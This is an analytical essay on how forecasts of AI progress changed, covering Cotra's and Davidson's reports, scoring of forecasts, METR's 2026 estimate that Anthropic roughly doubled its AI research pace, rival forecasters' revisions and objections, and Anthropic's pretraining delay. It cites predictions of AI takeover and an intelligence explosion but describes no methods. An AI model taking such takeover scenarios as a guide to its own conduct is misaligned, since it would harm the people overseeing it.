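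The change in belief had little effect on spending. Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy should in theory now put more money into AI risk relative to areas such as biological risk, but it had already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it lacked the staff to find and assess grants. Cotra expected the largest change in behaviour to be more forceful recruiting for AI safety work. Cotra was also starting to consider whether fairly limited AI systems could make very fast progress on safety in the months before more dangerous ones arrived, which is the idea behind the foundation's standby team.

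### The reception of Davidson's report

Davidson's report came out in 2023, after Cotra's revision, but Cotra had already seen some of the research. According to an Astral Codex Ten passage collected on the page *Ajeya Cotra*, part of the move to 2040 came from Cotra reading Davidson's framework and being convinced by it. Cotra's own account also gives this reason, but lists it fourth.

According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the feedback from AI research moved the biological anchors median from 2053 to 2043. That ten-year shift is as large as Cotra's whole revision, so Cotra can't have adopted the full effect unless the three reasons ranked above the feedback had no net effect. The two forecasts shouldn't count as independent support for a date around 2040, since one had influenced the other.

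The report changed the subject of debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* introduced its forecast to the blog's readers, and researchers later argued about the parts of the loop, such as returns to research and experiment compute. Better inputs can also change the model's forecast greatly. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

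No funder seems to have publicly attributed a grant to the report. Funders seldom explain their grants in enough detail to rule out its influence, and Cotra's account shows how a funder could accept a conclusion without changing its budget.

### How forecasts scored

If models and agendas had improved people's forecasts, the accuracy of recent forecasts might show it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd against 18 months of AI progress. Todd writes about AI and joined a forecasting panel in August 2025.

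| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
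| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on national output or employment.

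These misses aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because AI began improving faster in 2024 and anyone who expected a return to the old trend would have been wrong about several measures at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. But earlier benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction, as Cotra noted in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

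In a March 2025 article, Todd broke AI progress into four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building them into agents. All four have kept driving progress, but three or four of the article's roughly seven projections underestimated its pace. Like Cotra, Todd chose sensible parts but set some of their values too low.

Todd attributes the early errors mainly to splitting the difference between the old trend and the faster one, and to misreading benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards, although the improvement covers less than a year.

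The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But it put the largest AI company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, expected full automation of coding in 2029 and the early 2030s, later than the scenario did. A detailed breakdown may have helped *AI 2027*, but company leaders also did well, often without publishing any model. Forecasters may have scored well mainly because they already expected AI to move fast.

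### Analysis or new capabilities

Perhaps people changed their minds because they saw what new AI systems could do, and the models only gave them a respectable way to explain the change. Some recent revisions do start from observations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises its forecast for AI progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to a decent amount faster, partly because AI could complete very large software tasks with easy-to-check results. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) revises the chance of very short timelines based on that year's new AI models.

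Cotra's account doesn't fit this explanation well. Its four most important reasons are about what transformative AI would need and how AI progress speeds up further progress. Some of its observations of new systems support an earlier date, and others a later one. For example, Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models by 2022, and counted that as a reason for a later date. Still, GPT-3 came out a month before Cotra finished most of the work on the 2020 report, and watching language models write code over the next two years may be why the lower bar seemed reasonable.

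Seeing new capabilities clearly isn't enough for an accurate forecast. The researchers who predicted a mathematical breakthrough in 2054 had already had access to GPT-4 for nearly two years. An observation changes a forecast only if the forecaster has some idea of what it implies, and breaking down the question can supply that idea. Redwood Research argues that more useful AI speeds up AI research, so seeing more useful AI raises estimates of both current progress and its future rate. The post on GPT-5 extrapolates from task lengths that double every 170 days and finds that, in about four years, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

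To separate the two influences, someone would have to show the same new AI results to two similar groups, give only one of them the breakdown, and compare how far their forecasts moved. The foundation could try a small version by asking half its trustees to forecast after seeing a demonstration of current AI, and the other half after seeing both the demonstration and the staff's model. With so few trustees, the result would be only suggestive, but several foundations could pool their results.

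| Case | What was answered | Who changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' project lists | Several items, mostly by other researchers years later | One outsider chose a project from a list | Good for that choice, none for the rest |
| Discontinuity study | How often 38 past trends jumped | Grace came to think jumps more common | Fair: a stated reason, but no earlier number |
| Dafoe's and Karnofsky's agendas | Some questions on measuring progress, and part of the takeoff question | Nobody on record | Very weak |
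| Sempere's list | Mostly questions that events settled | Nobody on record | Very weak |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Spending and computing prices, but not algorithmic progress | Critics and later modellers took up its framework | Good for the subject of debate, weak for beliefs |
| Cotra's revision, 2022 | Which inputs to the 2020 forecast had changed | Cotra moved from about 2050 to 2040, with little effect on grants | Strong, though the size of each cause is unknown |
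| Davidson's report | How long takeoff would last under stated assumptions | Cotra, by part of those ten years | Good that it had an effect, poor on how much |
| Todd's scoring | Which forecasts were too slow | Todd corrected two errors | Fair: mostly one person's account over a short period |

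## A measurement that changed forecasts in November 2026

One measurement in November 2026 came close to the standard of proof in the previous section. METR, the nonprofit that ran the developer trials, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. This answered the subquestion of how much AI is speeding up AI progress at a leading company. Within a week, some forecasters who had published their numbers less than three months earlier published new ones and explained the difference.

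### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and went through records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

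METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

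*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anyone outside the company who changed a forecast in response was therefore relying only partly on data and partly on METR's judgment.

### How METR arrived at a factor of two

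METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR, and Brinsa reports that the team wasn't unanimous. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to work such as deciding what to research.

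The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the construction of the scale. The scale matters because when a model goes from solving half of a set of tasks to solving 80%, it has improved more if the extra tasks are much harder than the others than if they are only slightly harder. Different assumptions about difficulty give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

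The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a poor estimate for Anthropic.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models, which METR dated by the day most Anthropic staff could start using them. These models make it hard to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier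 one also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump brings the next milestone closer only once, while a steeper slope keeps bringing it closer.

Sceptics had doubted the Mythos jump before METR began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, so that later models would fall back towards the old pace, and that it might tune its models to its internal benchmarks. The paper also mentions that the technologist Ramez Naam had used Claude to recalculate Mythos Preview's score. METR's access helps with the first doubt, because it saw Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. The access helps less with the second, because AECI is Anthropic's index and METR warns that the benchmarks in it are increasingly saturated.

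A speedup of this size doesn't have to come from AI doing research, since Epoch AI found a trend roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for other models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. One researcher used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now reports trying far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

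### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI progress has doubled in speed, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step splits effective compute into software and computing power. Suppose better software used to provide two doublings of effective compute a year and larger training runs provided one. Doubling the total rate means going from three doublings a year to six. If training runs still provide one, software has to provide five, which is 2.5 times its old rate. If software and training runs used to contribute equally, software has to speed up threefold. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration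 and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiment compute. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so if experiment compute keeps growing as before, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speedup, a factor of 4 to 9.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. Suppose total research effort used to double every year and software now improves 2.5 times as fast. Reaching that pace takes an uplift of 6.25. Keeping it up requires research effort to grow 5.7-fold a year (2^2.5) instead of twofold, so the necessary uplift is about 10.5 after three months and about 18 after six. Cotra settles on roughly 10 and calls this very uncertain.

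Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This would achieve much more than having ten times as many researchers.

Each step magnifies any error in the one before. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the first two steps give an uplift of only about 3, close to Kwa's July estimate of 2.5, which was based on the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged. The second step also depends on labour's share of research. Software speedups of 2 and 3 require uplifts of 3.5 and 7.4 with Greenblatt's weight of 55%, but 8 and 27 with a weight of one third.

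Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 fits what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier Anthropic document in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, and suspected even those figures were inflated. Brinsa reports that METR treated the new polls as very loose evidence, and little can be inferred from them about whether the uplift is 4 or 10.

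METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better method, which METR tested in a small pilot. All participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each one Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. That is the gain from one model to another on one task. The uplift over having no AI would be 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure. But the design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second developer trial, because nobody had to work without AI.

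### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project published its revision on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues read METR's two estimates as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (On a ratio scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, Kokotajlo's model forecast, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. The acceleration was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

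In that August forecast, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and nobody else in the group had expected it sooner. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They also had other evidence, but named METR's report as the largest single influence.

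They tried several ways of getting from METR's estimate to a date:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Assume research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
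| Keep only the AI Futures model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but mostly because the methods share a source. If Anthropic's index or its staff's reports are misleading, several of these forecasts are wrong. The last method also takes its simulations from a model in which METR's result had less than a 4% chance. Either the world is on one of the model's unlikely fast paths, or the model is wrong in some way that the surviving simulations share. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast moved later, so a single earlier measurement would have helped a good deal.

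Tom Davidson revised two beliefs by different amounts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a strong update towards AI research being automated soon and a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. To explain the second, Davidson splits the feedback loop into three stages:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a great deal of extra labour.
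- **More labour produces more research effort.** This is only slightly stronger. Labour has evidently helped without faster growth in training compute, but a shortage of compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
- **More effort produces better AI.** This is a bit stronger, since METR thinks some of the gain in late 2025 came from causes other than AI.

The stages limit how a sceptic can respond. Someone who doubts that AI has sped up the research should conclude that each unit of research effort achieves more than they thought, which also implies a stronger loop. To avoid that conclusion, they would have to show that some other input, such as hiring or experiment compute, grew unusually fast.

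Mowshowitz lists Paul Christiano's new predictions, including possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, as a prominent response. He also reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He doesn't give an earlier figure for either, so the size of the change is unknown. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Before METR's report, he had also written, in the post whose definition of uplift appeared earlier, that a genuine fourfold labour uplift would radically shorten his timelines. If Cotra's inference is roughly right, uplift has reached that level.

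In the first of two posts, Mowshowitz describes making only minor updates, having already made the major ones, and criticises people for needing METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. In the second, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but later came to think that people, Tadepalli included, had updated too quickly.

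### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, begins with what happens after AI research is automated. METR measured progress towards that automation. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually accept that AI research could be automated soon, but they think AI will then struggle to collect data in other fields, or to improve at work that nobody can grade easily. METR didn't measure either of these, so its result shouldn't change their minds about them. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project expect a SAR to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else, but that was an assumption before METR's report and still is.

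The foundation's staff can tell from this objection which of their numbers METR can help with. By Cotra's first step, software may already be improving two to three times as fast as it used to. Efficiency would then double every 2.5 to 3.8 months instead of every 7.6, and the five doublings the staff assumed would take 13 to 19 months. The pace should be even faster by the time AI does nearly all the research, so a gap of less than twelve months now looks more likely than it did. But METR's work doesn't show whether getting from a SAR to AI that outclasses top experts takes five doublings or fifteen.

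Tadepalli next objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute, the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly gave its researchers more experiment compute, because a company ought to do so when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 if everything else is unchanged. That would explain about a third of a doubling in the speed of progress, leaving a factor of 1.6 for AI and other causes. If the same relationship holds for larger increases, experiment compute would have to be about three times its trend level to explain half.

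Whether to attribute such an increase to AI depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the extra progress. But an estimate of how fast software would improve on a fixed supply of chips has to exclude that progress, and the foundation's model starts from that case. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its experiment compute has grown since 2024.

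The third objection is that the labour uplift is implausibly high. In an earlier article, Tadepalli used an uplift of 7, which in Greenblatt's model makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli later worked out that this uplift implies Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models. The 98% figure fits a rule in which making every researcher seven times as fast is worth 49 times the headcount (7²), so one researcher in 49 with the models would be enough to match the full staff without them. Under the same rule, Cotra's tenfold uplift would imply keeping one in 100.

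OpenAI has asked its researchers a question of this kind. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher.

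The question is better than "how many times faster are you?" because it asks people to consider what they would lose. People may also be more willing to call themselves 12 times as productive than 1,100% more productive. The question also resembles the choice between people and AI that defines a SAR. But OpenAI's staff compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers exclude the benefit they already got from GPT-5.2. They also work at a different company, and may find losing 40% of their colleagues as hard to imagine as a month without AI.

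Tadepalli's figures of 1.24 for experiment compute and 1.12 for labour multiply to a speedup of about 1.4, which is less than a doubling. This is well below METR's main estimate but matches the estimate that includes all developers. Tadepalli's account therefore fits best if Anthropic's progress has sped up by much less than a factor of two. If the pace has doubled, something else must explain the rest, and a larger labour uplift is an obvious candidate.

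Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. Its latest models have caught up on public benchmarks, even though its own results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI uplift decided who was ahead, DeepMind shouldn't have caught up so easily. The evidence is indirect because, as Tadepalli acknowledges, Anthropic may still have much better models that it hasn't released.

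Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to these objections by early December. Davidson, who wrote four days before Tadepalli, had named hiring and experiment compute as possible exceptions and described an intelligence explosion as far from inevitable. The two differ mainly over how likely those exceptions are to apply.

### Why this answer moved people

The AI Futures Project could revise its forecasts in five days because its model already connected the speed of AI progress to the date of a SAR. The group only had to check which simulations matched METR's measurement. Davidson could do something similar with the three stages of the loop.

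The result was also a surprise. The AI Futures Project had thought it very unlikely, and METR's own staff hadn't expected much acceleration. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa's simple model had predicted in February that AI research would be 99% automated around 2032.

The evidence was less new than the reaction suggests. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and had given a figure of about 1.7 in its documentation for a Haiku model. Those figures came from a company that was about to sell shares. METR added data on newer unreleased models, a judgment that AI was the main cause, and its reputation for independence. Its judgment rests largely on redacted evidence, so that judgment and METR's reputation probably did as much as the data to change people's minds.

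This subquestion might not have ranked near the top. An indicator in a conditional tree needs at least a 10% chance of happening, and the AI Futures Project would have given "AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026" less than that. Suppose Kokotajlo had given it a 4% chance in August and thought it would raise the chance of a SAR before 2029 from 50% to 90%. He would then have expected the answer to remove only about 2% of his uncertainty about the SAR. Asking how large the speedup was would have been more useful than asking whether it passed a threshold, because a result of 1.0 or 1.3 would also have been informative. The foundation's staff should ask their trustees what they would believe after each of several possible results.

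### What Anthropic did

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold directly relevant to METR's question. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In its stock market listing filing, made the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

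That conclusion depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate in an earlier, vaguer period. If that rate was higher than METR's average, doubling the average isn't enough. But the policy also lets Anthropic count progress it only expects, and requires little evidence that AI is the cause.

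Anthropic's earlier statements show that a conclusion can depend on rounding. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this claim because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. With uncertainty this wide, that figure doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

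It is hard to tell whether METR changed Anthropic's position. Anthropic must have seen METR's draft to redact it, so METR's conclusions may have influenced the wording of the filing. But Anthropic also had all the underlying data and had been close to the same conclusion in August.

The clearest change in behaviour came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay contradicted the position Tom's Hardware had reported in June, that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival labs verifiably did the same.

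METR's report probably wasn't the main reason for the delay. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, when METR was only a month into its work, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came during a month of public alarm that METR had helped cause. That alarm may have made the delay easier to justify to staff and investors, but nobody has documented this. The AI Futures Project, which had asked for an industry-wide pause, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
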